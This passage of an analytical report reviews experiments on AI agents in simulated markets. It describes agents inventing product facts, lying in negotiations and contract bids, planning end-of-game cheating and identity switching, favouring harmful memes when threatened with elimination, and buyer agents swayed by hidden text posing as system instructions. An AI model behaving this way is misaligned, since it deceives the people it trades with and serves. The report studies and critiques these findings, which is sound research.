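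Agents whose services do hidden harm to outsiders are more like New York's inspection garages. A principal who asks for the cheapest delivery or the fastest data may be satisfied with an agent that gets it by overloading someone else's website. New York could withdraw garages' inspection licences, and in 2010 it revoked 66 and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence would matter much less to a seller that can reopen under another name.

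Shleifer's mechanism applies less directly to agents, because falling prices make an agent's owner poorer, not the agent. The owner may respond by giving the agent looser instructions or choosing a different model. A shoemaker with no sales has to lower standards or close, but the agents that described the contact database accurately, and were never selected, had no income of their own to protect. Whether such restraint lasts depends on whether owners keep agents that earn them nothing.

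## Does selection for market success make agents behave worse?

An owner who keeps only the agents that earn money will eventually drop the ones that described the contact database accurately. Several experiments apply this kind of pressure. Some remove the agents that run out of money and copy the successful ones, as in Alchian's account of firms. Others train a model on whatever won customers, or let an agent rewrite its own instructions after it loses a sale.

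### Agents that didn't know the rules

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market in which the agents could not have planned anything. Twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, spent 25 rounds answering arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong.

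An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". They did not tell the agents or the model rewriting the prompts how the market paid. The agents had no memory and never learned whether an answer was right.

One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them write as much as they liked. Another had no fines but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A third version, the control, had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and any agent could supply the prompt for a replacement. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

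| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The bankruptcy rule explains why the charge worked so fast. An agent that writes 309 tokens earns 100 units and pays 309, so it loses 209 a round and goes bankrupt in round 5. One that writes 160 tokens loses 60 a round and lasts until round 17, which gives it many more chances to be copied. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens and can survive all 25 rounds only if it averages 140 or fewer. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even when it gets 80% of its answers right, and the average agent eventually did better than that.

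The surviving prompts in the market with fines included lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

Accuracy fell in that market even though nothing penalised it. The model multiplies large numbers by writing out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between output length and accuracy was 0.82, and it was almost as strong in the control. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selecting for one also changes the other. An owner who selects agents for one measurable quality may therefore change others that nobody priced or considered.

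In the control, where prompts were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it may mean that the model tends to add requests for careful work when it rewrites a prompt. In that case, part of the improvement in the market with fines would have happened without selection. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence that selection had an effect, because accuracy in the control moved in the opposite direction.

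Pilgrim and colleagues' design also produced part of the result, because agents in the market that charged for tokens earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. If buyers instead paid 100 units only for correct answers, and each token cost one unit, an agent with the careful agents' final averages would earn 94 units a round and spend 443, while a terse one would earn 10 and spend 160. Both would go bankrupt, the careful agent first. If a token cost a tenth of a unit, the careful agent would make about 50 units a round and the terse one would lose 6. Careful work has the advantage only while a token costs less than about 0.3 units. Checking the answers would therefore help buyers only if they also paid enough to cover the work.

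Selection can improve agents when they are paid according to the value of their work. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents cooperate on problems, and those that contribute to solutions accumulate wealth, survive longer and seed more new agents. This market rewards results, as the market with fines did, and later agents solved more tasks. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that worse agents are less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but point out that often nobody does.

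### Training on what sells

Companies can also train the model itself on the messages that customers preferred. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 8 billion parameters each.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played these people using short character sketches, including ones of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

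El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. Text feedback did the same, but also trained the model to predict the reasons audience members gave. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

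The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of the audience's choices above an even 50%.

| Harm | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 0.5 |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.9 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 3.0 |
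| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% | 4.9 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 3.0 |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 4.9 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.5 |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 2.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 7.5 |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% | 2.4 |

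Most harms rose, but from low levels, so the relative changes sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to about 49 after. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57. Llama's misrepresentation rose 14.0%, or about three extra pitches in 1,024. That is within the checker's own inconsistency, since it flagged 1.76% of the untrained model's pitches on one pass and 2.54% on each of two others.

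Some of the best-known pairs of figures in El and Zou's abstract also combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The paper's tables show that Llama made the 6.3-point gain through rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, with a gain of 5.9 points. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language, which came from Qwen, whose gain was only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from the same model and method. Correctly matched pairs still mostly show gains alongside more harm, but the amount of harm per point gained varies much more than the abstract suggests.

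The definitions are also broader than the labels suggest. The checker counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number that was missing from the source. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. That is a bad error in a news post, but most people wouldn't call it disinformation. An example from the sales task is closer to ordinary deception. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch promised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Such an unsupported claim might win a sale and leave the buyer with a case made of something else.

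El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The audience again chose the trained models more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The findings on sales and populism are therefore more robust than those on disinformation and unsafe acts.

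They also tested whether real people would prefer the trained model's writing. For 49 products, 38 participants compared a description by the untrained Llama with one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the result is less certain than its very small p-value implies. But it is still good evidence that training a model with simulated customers can make it write copy that people like.

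The test doesn't show that false claims won people over. The checker flagged only 2.60% of the trained Llama's pitches in the simulation. Even if every one of those won a sale that an honest pitch would have lost, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. Unless the checker missed a great many false claims, most of the gain came from pitches it didn't flag. The link between false claims and sales looks even weaker for Qwen's rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but barely increased sales.

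El and Zou also had no control like Pilgrim and colleagues'. They could have trained a model on randomly chosen pitches to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of the training process itself. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether customers rewarded the extra false claims or the training process made the models less accurate.

### Do false claims win?

Later experiments examined more closely which behaviours the reward encourages. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had to persuade a model playing a juror to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented facts. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's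 estimate of the chance of conviction.

After 100 steps of training against a juror who began with a 10% estimate of guilt, the prosecutors invented more than six facts per trial, up from about one. They also became much more persuasive. The smaller of the two main models raised the same juror's estimate by 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. The habit of inventing facts carried over to tasks the models had not trained on, including one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house.

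Wei and colleagues then compared 8,800 trials to see which tactics were associated with success, after adjusting for the strength of each case. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the tactics with the strongest association, as were some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward didn't favour dishonesty as such, but it didn't penalise it either, so training could increase whichever successful tactics were easier to find, honest or not. When the researchers subtracted points for dishonest or coercive tactics, the models used far fewer of them but were less persuasive than models trained without the penalty.

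The same pattern appears when agents bargain over a price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, and they exchanged messages as well as offers. The researchers trained some Qwen3-8B agents only to increase their own share of the gains from a deal.

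The trained agents got better prices and became less honest. On a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), training lowered sellers' scores by up to 0.72 points and buyers' by 0.35 in the situations they were trained for. Under one training method, the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the buyer, who would have done better not to buy.

But dishonest messages were only part of the method. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, trained buyers lost almost all of their price advantage, which suggests that they had relied on the messages. Trained sellers still got high prices without messages but closed hardly any deals. In one example, the trained model's messages were as bland and polite as the untrained model's, and only its offers were more aggressive.

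Training both sides together left them worse off overall, because the sellers gained less than the buyers lost. This was partly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In some conditions, total gains fell by as much as 14% of what was available. Hadfield and Koh feared this kind of waste from stubborn bargaining agents. The study trained only one small model, and its agents never met the same opponent again, so a reputation for hard bargaining could not hurt them in later negotiations.

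### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change without new training, by reflecting on a lost sale and revising its instructions. Ying, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Evolving Deception* (2026), using simulated contests for contracts. Two agents bid for a job, and a client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their statements. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs, skills and schedule. After one session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once. The researchers tested six models on 50 jobs.

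Among agents given no instructions about deception, win rates rose from 2–10% before the rewrite to 20–48% after it. The win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%.

Deception was already common before any rewriting, although Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. The six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite and in 90% to 98% after it. The rewrite made lying somewhat more frequent and the bids much more successful. The starting win rates are also hard to interpret, because the two bidders' rates added up to no more than 12% even though the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner.

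The contests gave honest bidders little chance. In the sample job, one bidder could meet only the budget and the other only the deadline. The client was told to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but could not check those promises. An honest bidder had to admit that it would miss one requirement, while a dishonest bidder could promise both. The winner never had to deliver, so it faced no refund, complaint or lost repeat business. Under Klein and Leffler's theory, even a very patient seller would cheat in these conditions.

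In a smaller test, Ying and colleagues told some agents to win without lying because lies would ruin their reputation. Google's Gemini then won every contest. But the test doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would do, because these agents still made false claims. Fewer of their turns contained falsehoods, yet Gemini and another model, Kimi, averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had rewritten their instructions freely.

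The study also provides little evidence about evolution in the usual sense, because no unsuccessful agents disappeared and no successful ones spread. A single rewrite by a single agent can't establish that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", as Ying and colleagues call it, which means one that rivals using other strategies can't displace once it is common.

### When survivors become more generous

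Selection for individual success doesn't always produce selfish agents. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment, using models that are now outdated, in which groups of 12 agents played a game. In each round, one agent could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. The incentives resemble a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent does best by keeping what it has while the others give.

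After 12 rounds, the half of the group with the most resources survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this went on for ten generations. Each agent was told that its goal was to finish with as many resources as possible.

Groups running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three runs out of five. Groups running on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five, although the decline was tiny in absolute terms because they gave little to begin with. The rule for survival was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. The starting point seems to have mattered, though with five runs that could also be chance. In the three Claude runs where cooperation rose, agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

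Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the changes in generosity may have come mostly from each model's existing tendencies, with selection contributing little. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Pilgrim and colleagues included a control to detect this kind of drift.

Tests of newer models also give mixed results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users copied whichever agents had earned the most in games about shared resources and public goods. Large groups ended up with mostly selfish agents and poor results for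 everyone. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the three games.

Group size may account for much of this disagreement. Between two players, retaliation hurts only the one who defected, but when hundreds of agents share a fishing ground, an agent that retaliates mostly hurts others that did nothing wrong. Many of the costs that markets impose on outsiders are more like the fishing ground than the two-player game.

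### How much of the harm needs bad intent?

Pilgrim and colleagues' market filled up with agents that gave wrong answers, even though the agents had no way to know that wrong answers were profitable. Selection can therefore make agents behave worse without any of them intending it, as Alchian and Hendrycks argued. An owner who saw only the balances would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Deception is harder to attribute to selection alone. Ying and colleagues found in their bidders' reflections that, after free rewriting, Gemini had explicitly chosen to deceive in 80% of its turns. The bidders knew they were competing and could work out that a false promise would help, so they chose to lie without selection having to remove the honest bidders.

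Wei and colleagues' prosecutors are somewhere in between. They often said yes when the researchers asked whether invented facts were true, and they got worse at spotting inventions as training went on. Some of their falsehoods were probably mistakes that training had rewarded. But ignorance wasn't the main problem, because models trained to recognise invented facts almost perfectly used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. Changing the reward affected those tactics much more than improving the models' knowledge did.

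Selection can change behaviour a lot without bad intent, but the direction depends on what the payment rewards and how the model behaved at the start. Selection for profit raised accuracy in one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets and destroyed it in another. Their study is the only one of the market experiments with a control that separates the effects of selection from the side effects of rewriting or training, but it tested arithmetic, not honesty. The claim that selection by itself makes agents more deceptive is plausible but has much weaker support.

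None of the experiments with customers let them return, share information with each other or refuse to pay for what they received. Vallinder and Hughes did give their agents information about how a partner had treated others. When they cut this record from three past interactions to one, cooperation among the Claude agents increased by less.

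## Do selling agents mislead buyers, and does it pay?

Selection, training or rewriting shaped the agents in those experiments. Many companies will instead take a model as its developer supplies it and tell it to sell. The most careful test of this approach so far is the market in which a contact database passed as a product scraper.

### Ten sellers and 360 questions

Tang and colleagues chose ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, where vendors charge for programs that collect web data. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and checked whether it returned each of 12 facts, such as a price or a follower count. This showed which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, the two best tools answered 92% and 83% of the questions, and four tools answered none. A buyer who picked a tool at random would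 succeed 28% of the time, and one who picked the best tool for each question would succeed 98% of the time.

The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, a buyer read ten descriptions of up to 300 characters, in random order, and picked one tool. It saw no vendor names, ratings or usage figures, and it had no memory of earlier questions. Each seller saw what inputs its tool accepted, one real example of its output, every current listing, and how often buyers had just chosen each tool. It could rewrite its listing before each of 19 rounds. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models.

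Listings came to claim more facts under all five models. Some of this was useful, because sellers replaced vague phrases such as "all product data" with named facts. But under every model, sellers also claimed facts that their tools failed to return for most products. A seller could do this in good faith, since it saw only one example, and a tool that finds the brand of one product may miss it for most others. Under four of the models, sellers mostly claimed facts that their example showed. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of a listing's claimed facts were missing from the seller's example.

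The table gives the Amazon results, averaged over the last five rounds. An overclaimed fact is one that the tool returned for fewer than half the products.

| Who wrote the listings | Overclaimed facts per listing | Best tool's share of choices | Questions answered (Claude Code, Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors, at the start | 0.4 | 63% | 88%, 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.9 | 70% | 92%, 91% |
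| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1 | 49% | 93%, 83% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.6 | 47% | 94%, 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.2 | 21% | 90%, 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.6 | 11% | 31%, 29% |

Under four models, the buyers did about as well as before. Their success never ended more than seven points below where it started on either platform, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets. The best tool often lost customers, but they went to other tools that could answer their questions. Under Gemini, however, buyers' success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

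### Why copied listings stop carrying information

Suppose two tools out of ten can return a product's bestseller rank. If only those two claim to, a buyer who picks a tool that makes the claim always gets an answer. If four other sellers add the claim, the same buyer succeeds one time in three. If all ten make it, the buyer succeeds one time in five, which is no better than picking at random. The two good tools still work as well as before, but their sellers can't easily stand out again by adding words, because a rival can copy them in the next round.

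Gemini's sellers copied the most popular listings. In one Amazon round, six tools opened with the same sentence. The buyers then picked whichever tool came first in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% under the other models. The list was in random order, so these choices were effectively random.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and nobody can check. Theory predicts that if every seller wants to be chosen regardless of what its tool can do, all of them will make any claim that helps, until buyers learn nothing from the claims. Only one of the five models reached that point within 20 rounds, although all five had the same incentive.

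Exaggeration won buyers for the sellers of weak tools. No buyer chose one of these tools while the vendors' own listings were up, but by the end of the Gemini markets, weak tools got between a quarter and two fifths of the choices. The sellers as a group gained nothing, because there were always 360 choices to share. On Amazon, the best tool fell from about 227 choices a round to about 40. Unlike the sellers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the seller of a useless tool has no honest sales to lose, so it still gains after everyone else has exaggerated too.

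Sellers running on Gemini behaved better when asked to. In shorter reruns on Amazon, Tang and colleagues added one sentence telling them to describe only what their tools returned. Buyers then succeeded 94% of the time in the later rounds, compared with 41% under the original instruction. When the researchers instead told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, buyers succeeded 30% of the time. Sellers running on GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much the same under all three instructions. Asking for honesty doesn't always work, though. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Mingdai Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents instructed to beat a rival invented product features even after being told to be honest.

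All the sellers in a market ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether restrained sellers would lose customers to exaggerating ones, as the selection argument predicts. The design also gave buyers no way to punish a seller, since they couldn't remember a bad tool, warn each other or see a rating. The results therefore show how sellers behave when deception doesn't lose them future business, the penalty that Klein and Leffler treat as the condition for honesty.

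### Buyers who take the first offer

Sellers may not need to deceive buyers who choose carelessly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied buyers' choices in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase was worth something to the customer only if it met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

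The buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. In the most balanced case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the preference for first offers gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business selling to such agents would gain more from replying a second sooner than from improving its product.

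Taking the first offer doesn't hurt a buyer if all the offers are equally good, so these rates don't measure how much buyers lost. Another test comes closer, because it measured the value customers got. When the researchers lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred, that value fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which they ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, so they weren't making the better-researched purchases that Collison hopes for.

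The researchers also let businesses put invented awards and customer reviews in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models paid businesses with false credentials more often, and businesses that used hidden text posing as system instructions often received all of these models' payments. So whether misleading buyers pays depends on the buyer's model as well as the seller's.

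None of these models is newer than 2025, and better ones may compare offers more patiently. But more capable buyers didn't solve the problem in the tool markets, where Claude Code and Codex ran on much newer models. They chose well while the listings differed. Once the listings were alike, they had nothing to compare and, unlike the customers' agents in the Microsoft market, couldn't question a seller before choosing.

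The market was also static, in that no agent learned from a bad purchase. A customer who asked for an outdoor table but was seated indoors could not avoid that restaurant the next time.

### When buyers can rate sellers

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents made goods of high or low quality and sold them to other GPT-4o agents. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs up or down. Each seller's totals became public after a delay. Buyers and sellers both remembered earlier rounds.

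The platform fixed the prices. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item sold honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high quality. A deceived buyer lost $4. Cheating therefore earned the seller at least $2 more per sale than honesty, and honesty could be more profitable only if cheating led to the loss of later sales.

Under Klein and Leffler's formula, the threat of losing future profits should have deterred sellers from cheating. A seller that makes $4 in each period and has a discount factor of 0.9 stands to lose future profits worth 4 × 0.9 / 0.1 = $36, far more than the $2 it gains by cheating once. Even if buyers detected only one cheat in ten, the expected loss would be $3.60, still more than the gain. Yet sellers passed off low-quality goods as high quality in an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales, or 13%.

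One reason is that the simulation had an end, whereas the formula assumes that business could always continue. A seller that knows when the market will close has nothing to lose by cheating on the last day. When the researchers questioned the sellers about their plans, every one intended to cheat near the end, and about 63% planned to leave and return under a new identity. Questions about particular weaknesses may have suggested some of these ideas. But people behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose 44% before they left the site.

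Cheating was profitable on any one sale, but a second version of the market suggests that it cost sellers money overall. Here, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it. If a challenged claim was false, the seller lost the stake, so cheating earned $6 without a challenge but lost $2 with one. If buyers challenge a share q of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when q is above one quarter.

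Sales of misdescribed goods fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, and the sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Profit per sale barely changed, from about $3.46 to $3.52, so nearly all the gain came from buyers' willingness to buy more. Akerlof thought dishonesty would destroy this kind of honest trade. The result is encouraging but rough, since it comes from five runs of each version, and the amount of cheating without the stakes varied widely between runs.

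### One deceiver with nine names

Ratings are also less effective when a seller can discard a bad one, as Friedman and Resnick showed in theory. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One agent secretly ran three, six or nine of the seller identities. The researchers had set it up to cheat, so the experiment shows how well buyers cope with fraud but not whether a model would choose to commit it.

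All of the deceiver's cars were in poor condition and worth about $5,000 each to a buyer. It advertised them as better, using five writing styles to make the listings look different. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's rating (the share of positive votes among its last ten). The deceiver retired any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. Newcomers therefore began with a good reputation, whereas Friedman and Resnick thought markets would need to distrust them.

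The deceiver took less than 5% of all revenue with three identities and 10% to 17% with nine, depending on which model the buyers used. That is a poor return, since the nine identities made up three quarters of the sellers. The three honest sellers in that case shared at least 83% of the revenue, so each averaged more than all nine false identities combined. Revenue understates how well cheating paid, because the deceiver's cars were worth so little that a larger part of each dollar was profit.

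The damage to trade was more noticeable. Buyers made about ten bids per round when the deceiver had three identities and six when it had nine. Karten and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers avoiding suspicious listings, which again fits Akerlof's theory. Some of the fall may reflect supply, since the false identities replaced honest sellers and left only three honest sellers in the market.

Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings while the deceiver's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A careful buyer could have used this gap, but buyers didn't use it consistently. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on buyers acting on published evidence of cheating, and agents that can process every rating in a market may still give ratings too little weight. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three runs per setting.

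### Harm under threat of elimination

Sellers in these markets had a reason to cheat, though not always a good one. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) examined a case where the harmful choice was also worse for the agent. Their agents competed for attention rather than sales. In each round, an agent read about a real viral event, picked a meme (a humorous captioned picture) and posted it to a community on a simulated Reddit. Popular posts earned points called karma.

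Some memes were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mocked a disability or religion, presented invented claims about a public figure as fact, or called for violence. Such posts hurt people outside the deal. But the category was broad, and when the researchers sorted 380 of the agents' harmful choices by hand, they judged 228 to be merely edgy.

In the relaxed version, an agent had to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the pressured version, the target was 50,000, the prompt described a run of losses, and the agent would be eliminated if its karma fell below 10,000. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The increase appeared in the first rounds and did not grow as losses accumulated.

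Sakib and colleagues then varied the parts of the prompt separately, using three of the models. A higher target, threatening language or an order to maximise karma did not increase harmful choices when used alone. Adding the elimination rule, even in calm language, raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, though the confidence interval for the increase is wide (1 to 17 points). This suggests that an owner who replaces the lowest earners could change agents' behaviour by telling them about the policy, before removing any of them, and that this effect would add to that of selection itself.

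Lei and colleagues found no similar effect when they gave their sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or debts. Sellers who received these messages made between 7 and 10 dishonest sales on average, compared with 45.8 in the market without them. Unlike the other sellers, they could also talk to each other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of financial stress. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every kind of pressure makes agents behave worse.

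Agents can favour harmful posts even when their own survival isn't at stake. When the same three models advised a client instead of posting for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9 points more often on average.

### Did the less harmful agents win?

Harmful memes were a bad bet because the researchers made them one. If a meme has a base score of b, a harmless post in the right community earned 6b. A harmful post had a 30% chance of removal, which cost the agent 4b, so it earned on average

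0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

Harmful memes had slightly higher base scores, but in all 98 events the best harmful option was worth less than the best harmless one, on average about half as much. The prompt included the risk of removal but not the scores. Agents that expected shocking posts to earn more were wrong about this market, though such posts might earn more in a real one.

In a tournament between all ten models, the three agents that made the fewest harmful choices (22% to 23% of their posts) took the top three places, and the two that made the most (88% and 92%) came last. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between harmlessness and success. This is weak evidence because, with only ten agents, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The final standings in the paper imply a stronger correlation of about 0.88. Even that wouldn't show that markets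 reward good behaviour, because the scoring rule guaranteed that harmful posts would earn less on average. The models also differ in other ways that affect their scores, such as how well they match a meme to a community.

The finding that penalties did not deter agents also needs careful interpretation. After a round in which the platform removed an agent's post, the agent's next choice was harmful 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. This gap could arise even if no agent reacted to removals, because agents that choose harmful memes more often also have more posts removed, and so make more of the choices that follow a removal. Suppose one agent always has a 90% chance of choosing a harmful meme and another always has a 20% chance. If the first has a post removed in 27% of rounds and the second in 6%, harmful choices make up 77% of the choices after a removal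 and 51% of the rest, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

In a direct test, the researchers raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and told the agents. Harmful choices rose by 6 points in the relaxed version and 2 in the pressured one, both within the margin of error. Lowering the chance to 20% increased harmful choices under pressure by 8 to 17 points in four models. Agents may therefore respond to a lower chance of removal, but raising it above 30% did not measurably reduce harmful choices.

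### Dishonesty that earns nothing

Klein and Leffler's theory explains when honesty is more profitable than cheating, but it predicts honest behaviour only if sellers recognise and follow the more profitable policy, or if the market removes those that don't. The agents often didn't follow that policy. GPT-4o sellers misdescribed goods in a market where honest sellers had far more to lose than to gain by cheating, at least until trading neared its end, and the meme agents chose posts worth half as much as the alternatives. Four of the five models in the tool markets may have made the opposite mistake by passing up sales they could have won by exaggerating.

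A model's habits can therefore matter more than the profit available, at least in the short run. Over time, owners could correct unprofitable dishonesty by copying the agents that earn the most. Suppose dishonest agents start with half of a market, and each review halves the ratio of their business to everyone else's. After five reviews, they would have about 3% of the market. Owners would have to compare the agents' earnings, but wouldn't need to know which had lied.

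The same owners would reinforce dishonesty where it pays, as it did for the seller of the contact database.

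## Do rival agents undercut to ruin or fix prices?

In Tang and colleagues' tool markets and Lei and colleagues' market for goods, the platform set the prices, so sellers could compete only on quality and description. When agents set their own prices, similar models have produced opposite results. In one experiment, most sellers cut prices until they went bankrupt. In several others, sellers kept prices close to the monopoly level, sometimes after negotiating a cartel in writing. The choice of model explains part of the difference, and each market's rules probably explain some of the rest.

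### Price cuts in a market with overheads

Karten and colleagues built a simulated market called The Crash, in which five firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads, and decided daily what to charge and how much stock to buy. Firms saw their rivals' prices from the previous day and their own results from the previous three. About 30 buyers arrived each day, looked at a few firms picked at random and bought from the cheapest of those. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market permanently.

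In the main setting, one model ran all five firms, and each buyer compared three of them. Karten and colleagues ran this market three times per model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Firms run by Gemini and GPT first undercut each other until some were ruined. The survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them, so buyers gained only during the price war.

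The way buyers chose a firm helps explain why so many firms failed. If all five prices differ, the cheapest firm sells to every buyer who sees it, which is 60% of them. The second cheapest sells to 30% and the third to 10%. The two most expensive firms sell nothing, because any buyer who sees one of them also sees a cheaper firm. With 30 buyers, the five firms make 18, 9, 3, 0 and 0 sales, even if the highest and lowest prices are only a few cents apart.

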